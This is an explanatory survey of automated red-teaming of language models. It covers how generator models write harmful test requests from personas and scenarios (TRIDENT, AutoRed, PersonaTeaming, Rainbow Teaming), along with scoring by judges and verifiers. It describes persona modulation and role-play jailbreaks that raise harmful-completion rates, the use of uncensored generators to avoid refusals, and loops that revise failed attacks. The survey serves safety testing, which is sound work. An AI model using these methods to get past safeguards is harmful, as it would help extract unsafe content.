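# Persona-Based Generation of Red-Teaming Instructions

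## Red-teaming instructions and the role of personas

Red-teaming a language model means sending it requests meant to elicit harmful content, so that its developers can find and fix its weaknesses. The term comes from the military. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces the practice to 1960s simulations in which the United States tried to anticipate Soviet threats. For AI, *STAR* (2024) adopts the definition of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, under which red-teaming means testing AI systems in an organised way to find harmful capabilities and outputs.

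A red-teaming instruction is a request meant to make a language model respond unsafely. Developers want thousands of them, both to measure how often a model fails and to train it on instructions paired with safe replies. Having another language model write the instructions costs less than having people do it, but the model tends to repeat the same few requests. One remedy is to have the writing model adopt many different personas. A persona is a short description of a person's role, background, goals and manner.

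### Generator, target and judge

In automated red-teaming, a generator model writes the instructions, a target model answers them, and a judge decides whether each answer is harmful.

Suppose a bookshop's chatbot must never reveal the ending of a detective novel, and a spoiler counts as harm. A tester prompts the generator to write a customer's question that might draw out an ending. The generator writes: "My book club meets in an hour and I am forty pages short. Who took the necklace?" The chatbot, which is the target, replies that it was the gardener and explains how. The judge receives the question, the reply and a rule that a reply is harmful if it reveals the solution, and returns the verdict "harmful". If the target had only recapped the early chapters, the verdict would have been "safe".

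Testers usually sum up many such verdicts as an attack success rate, or ASR:

ASR = (J₁ + J₂ + … + Jₙ) / n

Here n is the number of instructions, and Jᵢ is 1 if the judge labels the response to instruction i harmful and 0 otherwise. If 30 of 200 questions lead to a spoiler, the ASR is 15%.

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviews 76 red-teaming papers, 66 of which report an attack success rate (ASR). However, it found that different judges can reach different verdicts on the same response. The papers used classifiers (39 papers), language models with a judging prompt (35), searches for refusal phrases (14) and human readers (13), and many combined several of these. The most common classifier was Llama Guard, which labels text safe or unsafe under a fixed list of hazards.

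### From human testers to model-written instructions

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States to hold open-ended conversations with an AI assistant and try to make it misbehave. After each turn, the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end, the worker rated the attempt's success from 0 to 4.

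The exercise yielded 38,961 attacks, but their variety was limited. About 50 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks. Some workers, who were paid by the task, reused one sentence pattern and swapped words in it. Nobody attacked the models' ability to write code, even though the training data included Python.

Human red-teaming is also expensive and hard to scale, and long sessions can distress the people who do it, as Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) note in *PersonaTeaming*. (Ganguli and colleagues, who warned their workers beforehand and let them choose topics within their own tolerance, recorded little distress.)

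Earlier in 2022, in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had used a language model to generate test questions instead of writing them by hand. Their target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. Gopher also generated the questions, and a smaller classifier judged whether the replies were offensive. Given a one-line prompt that opened a numbered list of questions, Gopher produced half a million of them. Only 3.7% drew an offensive reply, but that came to more than 18,000 failures.

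Perez and colleagues then trained the generator by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for questions that drew offensive replies. A penalty kept it close to its original behaviour. As they weakened the penalty, the attacks worked more often but the questions varied less. With the weakest penalty, more than 40% of questions succeeded, but the generator had converged on one pattern, with 78% of its questions containing the word "invisible".

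Human and model-written questions also differed in kind. In the set of human-written questions that Perez and colleagues used for comparison, 36% were offensive in themselves, against 2.3% of the questions from the untrained generator. They concluded that the two approaches find different failures. In published work the automated one now dominates: Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, collected 190 automated methods and 38 manual exercises. (By "instructions" they mean the brief that a red-teamer receives, which is a different thing from the test request.)

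### Why a model asked directly repeats itself

Reinforcement learning made the repetition extreme, but a model without that training also repeats itself. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a list of candidates, each with a probability. In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined these lists in 14 models and found that a few acceptable continuations hold most of the probability. Many other acceptable ones rank far lower, mixed in with continuations that would spoil the text.

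Drawing more samples therefore returns mostly the same high-probability candidates. Testers can raise the temperature, a setting that flattens the probabilities, but much of the probability then goes to unusable candidates. Cutting the list off at some rank does not solve the problem either, because a strict cutoff discards good candidates and a loose one admits bad ones. Banayeeanzade and colleagues proved that if a cutoff rule keeps nearly all output valid, the share of valid texts the model can still produce shrinks exponentially with the number of steps at which good and bad candidates are mixed.

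The effect is easy to see in harmless tasks. Banayeeanzade and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 kept answering Valparaíso when asked to name a random city. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models for *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, and 80.5% of them compared time to a river. Alignment training, the stage that makes a model helpful and safe, seems to be part of the cause. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) cites studies in which aligned models gave less varied output than their base models, and a later study in which aligned models did better when the comparison included quality as well as variety.

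The collapse in variety is only partial. Schaeffer and colleagues found a long tail of rarer comparisons even for time, which was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) found the same pattern in 1.1 million poems from 16 models, where stock words and rhymes were the most common but the rest showed real variety. Models can therefore produce less common material, and the practical problem is getting them to do it. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably raised the measured variety.

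Someone who needs many different instructions from a model can vary the prompt in several ways. One is to start from seed prompts, which are existing instructions that the model rewrites into new ones. Another is to work through a list of topics. Ge, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas*, object that rewritten items rarely differ much from their seeds, and that outside a narrow field nobody can list every topic worth covering. They added a persona to the prompt instead. Given the same request for a mathematics problem, a model wrote about fuel and distances with the persona of a removals driver, the speed of a reaction with a chemist's, and the period of a sound wave with a musician's.

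### Intent, wording and tactic

Unlike a mathematics problem, which only has to be new, a red-teaming instruction can be new in ways that matter very differently for safety, so it helps to separate the content of the request from its framing.

The intent is the harm an instruction is meant to bring about, and researchers sort intents into categories such as fraud or harassment. In the bookshop test, the intent is to learn the ending. The wording is the choice of words and tone, so "Who took the necklace?" and "I simply must know the culprit before supper" have the same intent but different wording. A tactic is anything added to defeat a refusal, such as putting the question into a cipher that the chatbot must decode before answering. Wu, Mao and colleagues (2025) base *TRIDENT*, their method for making datasets, on this division.

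A thousand rewordings of one question will look varied if we count the different words they use, but they test only one weakness. Adding attack tactics to them shows how reliably the model refuses under pressure, but still covers only one kind of harm.

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy et al., 2024) turns two of these dimensions into a grid. One axis has ten risk categories, which correspond to intent, and the other has ten attack styles, such as misspelling or role play, which correspond roughly to tactic. Each of the 100 cells holds the best instruction found so far for that combination of category and style. At every step, the method takes an instruction from the grid, picks a different cell, and has a model rewrite the instruction to fit that cell. If the rewrite is too similar to the original, the method drops it. Otherwise, the target model answers the rewrite, and a judge compares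 that answer with the target's answer to the instruction already in the cell. The cell keeps the instruction that led to the more unsafe answer.

After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the instructions in the grid succeeded against two Llama models from Meta, and 98% against two other open models. These figures aren't comparable to the 3.7% from Perez and colleagues, which is a share of every question the generator wrote, whereas the grid contains only instructions that survived repeated selection. The success rate also depends on the number of tries. In one test, Samvelyan and colleagues drew four responses to each instruction and counted a success if any one was harmful. Under that rule, an instruction that works 15% of the time on a single try would work about 48% of the time, if the tries are independent.

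The grid forces variety along its two axes, but researchers choose the categories and styles before the search begins. Deng and colleagues point out that such a grid also doesn't represent who is making the request. Two people who want the same thing may give different reasons, use different vocabulary and think of different pretexts. Personas were meant to supply those differences. PersonaTeaming adds them to a search of this type, while *AutoRed* (Diao, Mou and colleagues, 2025) uses them to do without seed prompts.

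### Three places for a persona

Papers often write "persona" without saying which part of the test receives it. There are three possibilities.

| Where the persona sits | In the bookshop test | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| With the generator, as a role to play while writing | The tester has the generator write as a retired teacher who runs a book club | Which requests get written, and in what style |
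| In the instruction, as its claimed sender | The question opens with "I am a retired teacher" | What the target reads about the person asking |
| With the target, as a role to play while answering | The tester has the chatbot answer as a gossiping bookseller | How the target behaves, including how readily it complies |

In role-play generation, the generator writes as the persona. The target doesn't need to see the persona description, only the finished question. This can widen the range of both intent and wording, because different people may want different things as well as speak differently. Assigning a role does not guarantee that variety. Feffer and colleagues found that briefs for model red-teamers typically open by assigning a role, often that of an expert tester, and a role that stays the same for every request adds no variety between requests.

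Claiming a sender adds information about who is asking without changing the request. Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Who's asking?*, call the target's estimate of that person the "user persona" and the role a tester assigns to the target the "system persona". They put first-person descriptions of the user's character before harmful requests to a Llama 2 chat model. Most of the unsympathetic descriptions made the model answer less often, and of the sympathetic ones, only curiosity clearly made it answer more often. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More* (2026), four small open-weight models also refused harmless requests more often when an unverifiable claim of authority came first.

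Persona modulation means giving the target model itself a role. The term comes from Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues (2023). Their paper, *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*, reports that the technique raised GPT-4's rate of harmful completions from 0.23% to 42.5%. Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic had already described "roleplay attacks" in 2022, which they found in their own informal testing but not in the crowdworker data they released. *Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023) measured a similar effect. ChatGPT responded to 97% of prompts that invited hateful remarks when given a persona of openly bad character, compared with 17% and 38% for two other personas. The effect varies by model. Among the four models in *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (2025), assigned personas consistently lowered refusals in Qwen, but raised them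 or had mixed effects in others.

Some papers also mix these uses. Wu and colleagues have their generator play personas, and they also list persona modulation among their jailbreak tactics. They describe it as adapting instructions to a persona's style, which is not what Shah and colleagues meant by the term. Diao and colleagues choose a persona to guide the generator and then put its description at the start of the finished instruction, so the persona is both the generator's role and the instruction's claimed sender.

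If the attack success rate rises after a team adds personas, the generator may have found requests that nobody had tried before, or the target model may have reacted to a self-introduction at the top of each request. Sending the same requests again without the introductions would help distinguish between these explanations.

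## From scenario to persona to instruction

A persona picked at random rarely comes with a reason to ask for anything harmful. A generator model writing as a removals driver must invent a motive, and it may invent much the same one for a chemist. Wu and colleagues avoid this in TRIDENT by starting from the harm. Their generator writes a scenario in which somebody does something wrong, infers who that person is (scenario-to-persona generation), and then asks questions in that person's voice.

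### The steps of the pipeline

People supply the list of harms and the prompts, and language models do nearly all the rest. Each step's output becomes part of the next step's prompt.

| Step | Input | Output | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose domains | The hazard list of the classifier Llama Guard 3 | 14 hazard domains, such as defamation and non-violent crimes | Fix the range of harms to cover |
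| Write scenarios | One domain | A short story about someone causing that kind of harm | Turn an abstract label into a concrete situation |
| Infer personas | One scenario | Personas, each with an occupation, personality traits and life experiences | Give each request an author with a motive |
| Expand personas | One persona and its attributes | A related persona with attributes of its own | Reach people and harms that the scenarios missed |
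| Write instructions | A persona, its attributes and the domain | Several questions in that person's voice | Vary both wording and intent |
| Filter | All the instructions | Instructions that Llama Guard labels unsafe and that do not closely repeat one another | Remove harmless and repetitive items |
| Write responses | One instruction | A reply that declines and offers other help | Supply the safe half of each training pair |

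Llama Guard's list follows the hazard categories of MLCommons, an industry consortium. The categories range from violent crime and privacy violations to false information about how to vote. They are defined by the responses they cover; the entry for non-violent crimes, for example, covers responses that "enable, encourage, or endorse" such crimes. Wu and colleagues use this list, which was made to classify finished text, as a list of subjects to write about.

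For each domain, the generator gets a one-line prompt that names the domain and requests a relevant scenario. In Wu and colleagues' example, it writes a story about Jack, whom young technology enthusiasts idolise and who secretly has designs on a large company. The generator then turns the story into a profile of Jack as a charismatic enthusiast who manipulates others, with "hacker" as his occupation, greed among his traits and a highly competitive upbringing. Wu and colleagues call these finer details the persona's "attributes".

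Much of that profile was already in the scenario, so the variety of the personas depends heavily on the variety of the scenarios. If the generator keeps writing scenarios about gifted, greedy young men, most of the personas will fit that description.

### One concert, four people

Here is an invented scenario from the domain of non-violent crimes, which includes fraud. A concert has sold out. Marco, a steward at the hall, is behind on his rent and notices that the fans outside will pay almost anything, so he starts selling the same seat to more than one of them. Lena, who has travelled for six hours, finds a stranger in the seat she bought.

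The generator can infer two personas from this scenario. Marco is a quick-witted steward who sees a sold-out night as a way to pay the rent. His attributes might be charm, impatience, a belief that fans can afford the loss, and a childhood spent helping on a market stall. Lena is a devoted fan who wants her money back and no longer cares who it comes from.

The generator then receives each persona in turn, with a request for a related one. Marco leads to his sister, who works in a print shop, and Lena leads to the moderator of the fan forum where she complains. Each of the four now asks questions:

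| Persona | Origin | Subject of one instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Marco, the steward | Inferred from the scenario | Selling one seat to two people |
| Lena, the fan | Inferred from the scenario | Passing her worthless ticket on to someone else |
| Marco's sister | Family tie to Marco | Making a souvenir ticket pass for a real one |
| The forum moderator | Shared interest with Lena | Hiding buyers' complaints about a seller who is a friend |

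With three questions from each persona, one scenario yields twelve instructions but fewer than twelve intents. Marco and Lena both want to deceive a buyer, though he would ask breezily and she would ask with a grievance. The moderator adds an intent that was not in the scenario, which is to conceal someone else's fraud.

The moderator might also want to spread a false rumour about a rival forum, which would be defamation. Wu and colleagues hope for this kind of drift and expect that enough related personas will lead beyond the starting domain, even to harms outside the list of 14. But two later steps limit it. The prompt for writing instructions includes the domain again beside the persona, so the moderator's request has to be about non-violent crime. The filter then keeps only what Llama Guard labels unsafe under the same list of hazards, so a request for an unlisted harm passes only if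 the classifier mistakes it for a listed one or finds some overlap. Wu and colleagues do find intents in their data that other datasets lack, but none of their comparisons leaves out the expansion step, so its contribution to that result is unknown.

Llama Guard also classifies each question without the story behind it. If the sister's third question were which card feels most pleasant to the touch, Llama Guard would label it safe and the filter would drop it. The filter would also drop a near-copy of Marco's first question, because it removes any new instruction that shares too many word sequences with an existing one.

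GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model with safety training, writes the replies. Its prompt states that all the messages are malicious and that each reply must name the harmful behaviour in a mild tone, show empathy, make specific suggestions, and end with encouragement. A reply to Lena would point out that reselling the ticket would cheat another fan, sympathise about the lost evening, and suggest that she ask the hall or her bank for a refund.

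Since the prompt presents every message as malicious, a harmless question that passed the filter would probably get the same gentle reproach. In one published example, the "instruction" contains no request, only a naval commander's vow to sink British ships, and the reply recommends constructive dialogue about colonial history.

The result is two datasets. TRIDENT-CORE has 26,311 pairs of instructions and responses. TRIDENT-EDGE has 18,773 pairs and modifies instructions from TRIDENT-CORE with known tactics for getting past refusals. Wu and colleagues do not report how many scenarios or personas they used, or how many rounds of expansion they ran. At twelve instructions per scenario, TRIDENT-CORE would need about 2,200 scenarios, even if the filter removed nothing. At a hundred per scenario, it would need about 260, and many more of its instructions would be variations on a shared story.

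### Persona Hub and six degrees of separation

Persona-to-persona expansion comes from Persona Hub, a collection of about a billion personas that Ge and colleagues built for making synthetic data of all kinds. They started with web pages instead of scenarios and asked a model who would be likely to read, write, like or dislike each text, a method they call text-to-persona. More detailed texts produce more specific personas, so an academic paper about superconductivity leads to a particular sort of physicist, while a vaguer text might lead only to "a scientist".

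Some people leave few traces on the web, and Ge and colleagues give children, beggars and behind-the-scenes film crew as examples. To create personas for such people, they had the model name someone in a close relationship with an existing persona. A nurse at a children's hospital led to a child, a shelter worker to a beggar, and a film's lead actor to a member of the crew. They repeated this six times for each persona that came from a web page.

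The number six refers to "six degrees of separation", the idea that a short chain of acquaintances connects any two people. Jeffrey Travers and Stanley Milgram tested it by asking volunteers to pass a document towards a stranger through people they knew. Wu and colleagues cite the same study to support their own expansion step.

Six rounds will produce more personas, but the theory does not guarantee that they will cover the population. The theory describes real social networks, where each person knows many others. If everyone had 100 acquaintances and no two people shared any, six steps would reach a trillion people. A model that names three contacts for each persona adds 729 personas in the sixth round and 1,092 over all six. It also tends to generate likely contacts, so it may give every nurse a child patient and never a landlord.

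The kind of link also affects how much each new persona differs from the last. Ge and colleagues use relationships between people, so the step from nurse to child changes age, occupation, knowledge and vocabulary at once. Wu and colleagues use shared attributes as well as relationships, and they prompt for a "relevant" persona. In their illustration, the greedy hacker leads to a cybersecurity consultant who is pragmatic and sceptical of altruism. The consultant has a different temperament and a more respectable job, but would still ask about computers.

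Expansion on this scale produces many near-identical personas, which Ge and colleagues removed in two passes. The first used MinHash, a fast way to estimate how many words two texts have in common:

overlap = distinct words in both texts / distinct words in either text

"A steward who sells concert tickets outside the hall" and "a steward who sells concert tickets outside the stadium" share eight of their ten distinct words, an overlap of 0.8. Ge and colleagues set the limit at 0.9, so both would stay. The second pass compared embeddings, vectors meant to capture meaning, and removed personas whose similarity exceeded 0.9. This can catch descriptions of the same sort of person in different words. After a check for low-quality descriptions, 1,015,863,523 personas remained.

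A limit of 0.9 is lenient, and Ge and colleagues suggest that someone who needs only a million items could lower it to 0.5. To defend the higher limit, they took pairs of personas with similarities of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and had a model write one mathematics problem for each persona, with random sampling turned off. More similar personas gave more similar problems, but the problems generally differed more than the personas did.

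That margin shrank when the prompt also specified a topic. Problems that had to involve finance and probability resembled one another more than problems with no required topic. TRIDENT's instruction prompt also specifies a topic, the hazard domain. If the result carries over from mathematics, two similar personas in the same domain will produce more similar requests than one would expect from Persona Hub's general figures.

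### A small model without refusals or examples

For TRIDENT, Wu and colleagues needed a generator that would write harmful requests, so they used a modified version of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 that its publisher labels "uncensored". Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Static Benchmarks* that safety-trained models often refuse to write such requests, and that the ones they do write tend to be stereotyped and simple.

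Another way to avoid refusals is to use a "helpful-only" model, which is trained to follow instructions but not to refuse, as in the pipeline described in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026). *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), a tool from Anthropic for testing how often a model shows a chosen behaviour, uses ordinary commercial models. One agent first explains the behaviour and why it matters to researchers, and the later agents receive that explanation, partly to prevent refusals.

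Wu and colleagues say that the size of their generator limits the variety and quality of the data, and that they chose it because they had limited computing power. They did not try a larger one, so it is hard to estimate how much this limited the data. A result from Ge and colleagues suggests that a stronger model would not necessarily add variety. Given pairs of almost identical personas, GPT-4o wrote mathematics problems that were about as similar to each other as those written by the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. But the problems were harmless, and the test did not include a model as small as TRIDENT's.

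The choice of model may matter more for what the instructions are about. Gupta and colleagues had several models write political questions for testing other models. GPT-5's questions were largely neutral, while Grok 4 wrote the most questions with a Democratic slant. Giving the writing model more time to reason made no meaningful difference. In TRIDENT, one small model writes the scenarios, personas and instructions, so any tendency it has can enter at all three steps, with no second model to offset it.

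TRIDENT's prompts also contain no examples of the desired output, which is called zero-shot prompting. Ge and colleagues explain that examples help the model meet the requirements more reliably but leave it less free to invent. Deng and colleagues, who include sample personas in their own prompts, warn that these may steer the results. When Gupta and colleagues added politically charged examples, their new political questions became charged too, in both directions.

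Examples may also bring little benefit. In another test, Gupta and colleagues gave models ten odd habits through hidden instructions and checked whether Bloom could tell them from unmodified models. It succeeded for nine of the ten without examples, and adding examples did not noticeably widen the gap. (The exception was a habit of self-promotion, which the unmodified model turned out to have as well.)

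Leaving out examples is reasonable for a dataset meant to be varied, but it probably makes the instructions less realistic. Ge and colleagues also tried a version with examples from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They inferred a persona for each real request and showed the model the two together. The new instructions read more like those of real users. TRIDENT's generator sees no such examples, so Marco may sound more like a language model's idea of a dishonest steward than a real one.

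### Other ways to link people and situations

Several teams have since combined personas and scenarios differently, some for purposes other than red-teaming. One approach replaces invented scenarios with recorded events. *Lost in Delusion* (2026), which examines how chatbots respond to users with delusional beliefs, builds 30 personas from patterns in 40 sources on real cases, including news reports, court filings and clinical case reports. Each persona's basic description includes details such as age, job, location and personality but no sign of distress, which is introduced separately as the simulated conversation moves through its phases. In TRIDENT, by contrast, the wrongdoing is part of the persona from the start.

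Starting from recorded events also leaves gaps. *Child Safety in Generative AI* (2026) takes 13 education incidents and has a small model write five harmful prompts for each, without using a persona. Most of the 65 prompts concern cheating or academic dishonesty because most of the incidents did. TRIDENT's fixed list of domains protects against this imbalance at the start, since every domain needs scenarios whether or not newspapers have covered it.

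The order of the steps can also change. For *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests AI agents, the generator starts with a role and by default writes three scenarios for it. The pipeline removes near-duplicates, and a judge model accepts or rejects the remaining scenarios and gives written feedback. If too few pass, the generator tries again, up to a set limit. TRIDENT checks nothing until it has generated the instructions, so a dull or implausible scenario can weaken every persona generated from it, and the filter can only discard the resulting instructions one at a time.

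Other pipelines separate the person from the harm. The one in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* produces training data for models that watch for misuse. From a written moderation policy, a model generates 10 personas and, separately, 200 scenarios, half of which a monitor should block and half of which it should allow. The pipeline then combines every persona with every scenario and both labels, and requests 15 exchanges for each combination:

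10 personas × 200 scenarios × 2 labels × 15 exchanges = 60,000

The model produced 53,333, and 46,623 remained after filtering. Each persona appears in both harmful and harmless exchanges, so a monitor cannot do well just by flagging certain kinds of people. TRIDENT does not prevent this shortcut, because nearly all its personas are derived from wrongdoers and its filter removes their harmless questions.

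Lee and colleagues use a similar separation to generate harmful comments for testing moderation systems. A model reads a Reddit discussion and infers a user profile with a short biography, favourite forums and a typical comment length. The pipeline then randomly pairs that profile with one of six trolling strategies. They reason that real people keep the same identity but behave differently from one situation to the next. *LLM Safety for Children* (2025) likewise has a model write a persona and a separate task (the child's goal in talking to the chatbot). With this separation, Lena could be the same fan whether she wants a refund letter, a fake ticket or revenge on Marco.

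In Bloom, a single step produces the situation and its simulated user together. A "diversity" setting controls how many scenarios are new and how many are variants. At 0.2, a set of 50 tests has 10 distinct scenarios and four variants of each. Gupta and colleagues found that variants of a scenario gave similar scores when the scenario almost always or almost never brought out the behaviour, and quite different scores when it was in between. Variants of scenarios at either extreme therefore add little information. The same may be true of extra personas in one TRIDENT scenario, although Bloom's variants can change more than the person.

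In *Persona Generators*, Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026) address how to spread personas out deliberately, a problem that expansion leaves open. They found that simply asking a model for diverse personas produces clusters of stereotypes. Their method first turns a short description of a setting into two or three axes along which people differ. For the concert, these might be how badly someone needs money and how much they care about rules. The generator then places each persona on the axes before filling in the details, so it has to include a poor fan who would never cheat and a rich one who would. In TRIDENT, by contrast, the prompt for a related persona contains only the persona it starts from, so a hundred scenarios could all lead to the same consultant.

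Paglieri and colleagues then improved the generator over 500 rounds with AlphaEvolve, a system that uses a language model to rewrite code repeatedly and keeps the versions that score best. On ten settings that were not used to improve it, the best version had a coverage score of 0.82, compared with 0.65 for a generator that Claude Opus 4.6 had designed for diversity and 0.73 for personas sampled to match the US population. The scores are based on questionnaires that a model answered as each persona, so they measure how widely the simulated answers differ. Nobody has yet checked whether the same personas would also write a wider range of red-teaming instructions.

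## Generating from ready-made personas and rewriting seed prompts

TRIDENT has to create a wrongdoer persona before it can write a request. AutoRed (Diao et al.) uses existing personas, most of whose descriptions mention no wrongdoing, and needs no seed prompts. PersonaTeaming (Deng et al.) rewrites existing harmful requests as different people might phrase them.

### Personas off the shelf

AutoRed uses 200,000 of the roughly one billion personas in Persona Hub. The public release listed in *Demand-Side Measurement for Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) also has 200,000, so AutoRed probably used all of it. Testers can now choose from larger collections. The same list, from August 2026, includes two with about a million personas each, one of them consisting of buyers for marketing research. *MatrAIx* (2026) describes 8.3 billion records, one million of which have been released for research.

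These collections differ in depth as well as size. An AutoRed persona is usually a single sentence, for example describing a responsible dog owner who wants to avoid giving a pet unnecessary antibiotics. In *DeepPersona*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) criticise most synthetic personas as shallow and build profiles with hundreds of attributes and roughly a megabyte of text each. They tested these profiles on personalised question answering and social surveys, so it is unclear whether the extra detail would help in red-teaming. Diao and colleagues plan to try more detailed personas.

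### Scoring instructions from 0 to 6

AutoRed's generator is Mistral Large 2, a commercial model that follows instructions well but has relatively weak safety training. It receives one persona at a time and writes a one-line question in that role. The prompt specifies no hazard and includes no sample request, so the generator has to choose a harmful subject that suits the persona. It writes ten questions for each of the 200,000 personas, for a total of two million instructions.

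Most of the generated instructions are useless. Some contain nothing harmful, such as a question written for the persona of a nostalgic Superman film fan about what we can learn from the villain's strategies. Others are so blunt that any safety-trained model refuses them.

To find the useful ones, Diao and colleagues first took 50,000 instructions and sent each to six small target models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. Llama Guard 2 judged the replies, and every unsafe reply added a point:

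score = S₁ + S₂ + S₃ + S₄ + S₅ + S₆

Here Sᵢ is 1 if model i gave an unsafe reply and 0 otherwise. In the bookshop test, the persona might be a retired beekeeper who reviews crime novels for a village newsletter, and the question might be which character readers should watch in the last chapter. If four of six small chatbots reveal the culprit, the question scores 4.

A copy of Llama 3 8B was then trained on the scored instructions as a verifier, which predicts the score from the persona and the question alone. The verifier scores all the remaining instructions in place of the six targets and the judge.

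The saving is easy to work out. Testing all two million instructions directly would take

2,000,000 × 6 = 12,000,000 replies,

and as many verdicts from the judge. Training the verifier took 50,000 × 6 = 300,000 of each, which is one fortieth as many. The verifier still has to read the other 1.95 million instructions, but it writes only one digit for each, while a target model writes a full answer. The generator's own work is no smaller, since Mistral Large 2 still has to write every instruction.

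The verifier makes mistakes, especially near the middle of the scale, and Diao and colleagues kept only instructions with the top two scores. The 820 that scored 6 became AutoRed-Hard, and the 6,342 that scored 5 became AutoRed-Medium. About one instruction in 2,400 made it into the Hard set, and about one in 270 made it into either set. Diao and colleagues list this low yield as one of the method's two main limitations.

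The six targets had at most 32 billion parameters, but the selected instructions also worked on larger models that were not used in the selection. AutoRed-Hard had an attack success rate of 82% against GPT-4o and 44% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. As with the grid in Rainbow Teaming, these rates describe only instructions that passed a strict selection. A question that small models cannot answer competently may score low even if a more capable model would give a dangerous answer, so AutoRed's selection probably misses some requests that matter only for stronger models.

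### Sending weak instructions back

Low-scoring instructions can go back to the generator for revision. The revision prompt contains the persona, the failed instruction and some general guidance, but not the reason for the failure, so the generator has to infer whether the question was too blunt or harmless. The verifier then scores the new version, which leaves the loop if it scores 5 or 6 and goes back again if it scores 0.

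Diao and colleagues tested this on 50,000 instructions that had scored 0:

| Round | Instructions reaching 5 or 6, revised by Mistral Large 2 | Instructions reaching 5 or 6, revised by Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 618 | 1,628 |
| 2 | 611 | 1,477 |
| 3 | 613 | 1,194 |

If each round produced one revision per instruction, Mistral Large 2 succeeded about 1.2% of the time, roughly three times as often as when it wrote from scratch. The success rate barely changed between rounds. Independent attempts with a slightly better prompt would likely produce the same pattern, so the figures are weak evidence that the generator learns from its failed attempts.

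The revised instructions did much better against real models. In the first round, those that reached 5 or 6 had an attack success rate of 61.5% against GPT-4o, compared with 6.0% for the originals. But this comparison includes only the small share of revisions that the verifier accepted. The originals were also unusually effective, succeeding ten times as often against GPT-4o as a separate sample of instructions that scored 0 (0.6%). This suggests that the loop is partly selecting near misses that the verifier had scored too low.

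The Hard and Medium datasets come from the first pass of filtering, so they apparently contain no revised instructions. The loop is better seen as a way to get more from material a team has already generated.

### Generators that produce nothing usable

AutoRed depends heavily on the choice of generator. Diao and colleagues repeated the generation step with three models on a smaller set of 50,000 and counted the instructions that the verifier scored at 5 or above. Mistral Large 2 produced 1,944, the much smaller Mistral 7B produced 4,512, and Llama 3 8B produced none.

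They attribute Llama's count of zero to its stronger safety training. They do not describe what Llama wrote instead, so it may have refused outright or written bland questions. Lack of ability seems a less likely explanation, because Mistral 7B is no larger and had the highest count. Llama 3 8B was also one of the six targets and the base model for the verifier, so with fine-tuning it could recognise effective instructions although it had produced none.

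Mistral Large 2's yield in this test was 3.9%, about ten times its yield in the main run, and the paper does not explain the gap. The ranking of the three generators is therefore more informative than the exact counts.

Diao and colleagues worry that suitable generators will become scarce as safety training improves. So far, testers have avoided this problem by using models modified not to refuse, as in TRIDENT. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, used two such Qwen models so that refusals by the attacking model would not distort the results for the target models.

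### Rewriting seeds in someone else's voice

PersonaTeaming, by Deng and colleagues, adds personas to an existing search method called RainbowPlus. It starts with up to 150 seed prompts from HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests, so it doesn't have to find a harmful subject.

*RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) keeps the grid from Rainbow Teaming but lets each cell hold every instruction that passes a threshold, not only the best one. In each round, a model writes a batch of rewrites instead of one. After the similarity filter, a judge estimates the probability that each of the target's answers is unsafe, instead of comparing answers in pairs. In the experiments, a rewrite stayed if that probability exceeded 0.6, and it could then start a later round. Against one target, the search collected about 10,400 distinct instructions, compared with 100 for Rainbow Teaming.

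PersonaTeaming adds a persona to the rewriting step. Deng and colleagues use two types:

| Type | What the description contains | Hand-written examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expert red-teamer | Name, age, occupation, location, professional background, skills or habits, and often a motive | A political strategist, a historical revisionist |
| Ordinary user | Name, age, sex, ethnicity, race, city, political views, religion and wealth, with everyday habits and uses of technology | A stay-at-home mother, a yoga instructor |

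The two profiles differ mostly in emphasis. The strategist's profile focuses on influencing voters and the reasons for doing so. The yoga instructor is 27, lives in Pittsburgh, has modest savings, distrusts some mainstream medicine and uses AI to help plan classes. Nothing in her profile suggests that she wants to cause harm, so the harmful content has to come from the seed prompt.

A tester can use one persona for a whole run or have a model generate new ones to suit each seed prompt. Models tended to write expert attackers even when the prompt asked for everyday users, so Deng and colleagues repeated the requirement throughout the prompt and explicitly ruled out hackers, analysts and other specialists.

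Nothing checks the profiles for consistency either. The hand-written strategist is 35 but has "over two decades of experience" in campaigns. Such inconsistencies may not matter for rewriting a prompt, but larger collections are designed to prevent them. The synthetic records in *MatrAIx*, for example, follow rules about which attributes can go together.

### Choosing between two personas

When a tester uses generated personas, PersonaTeaming has to decide whether each new one should replace the current one. The algorithm takes the seed prompt, the persona type and the current persona, and works in three steps:

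1. A model writes a new persona of the chosen type to suit the seed.
2. A judge model scores how well each of the two personas fits the seed, from 0 (unsuitable) to 1 (perfectly suitable).
3. The new persona replaces the current one if its score is at least as high.

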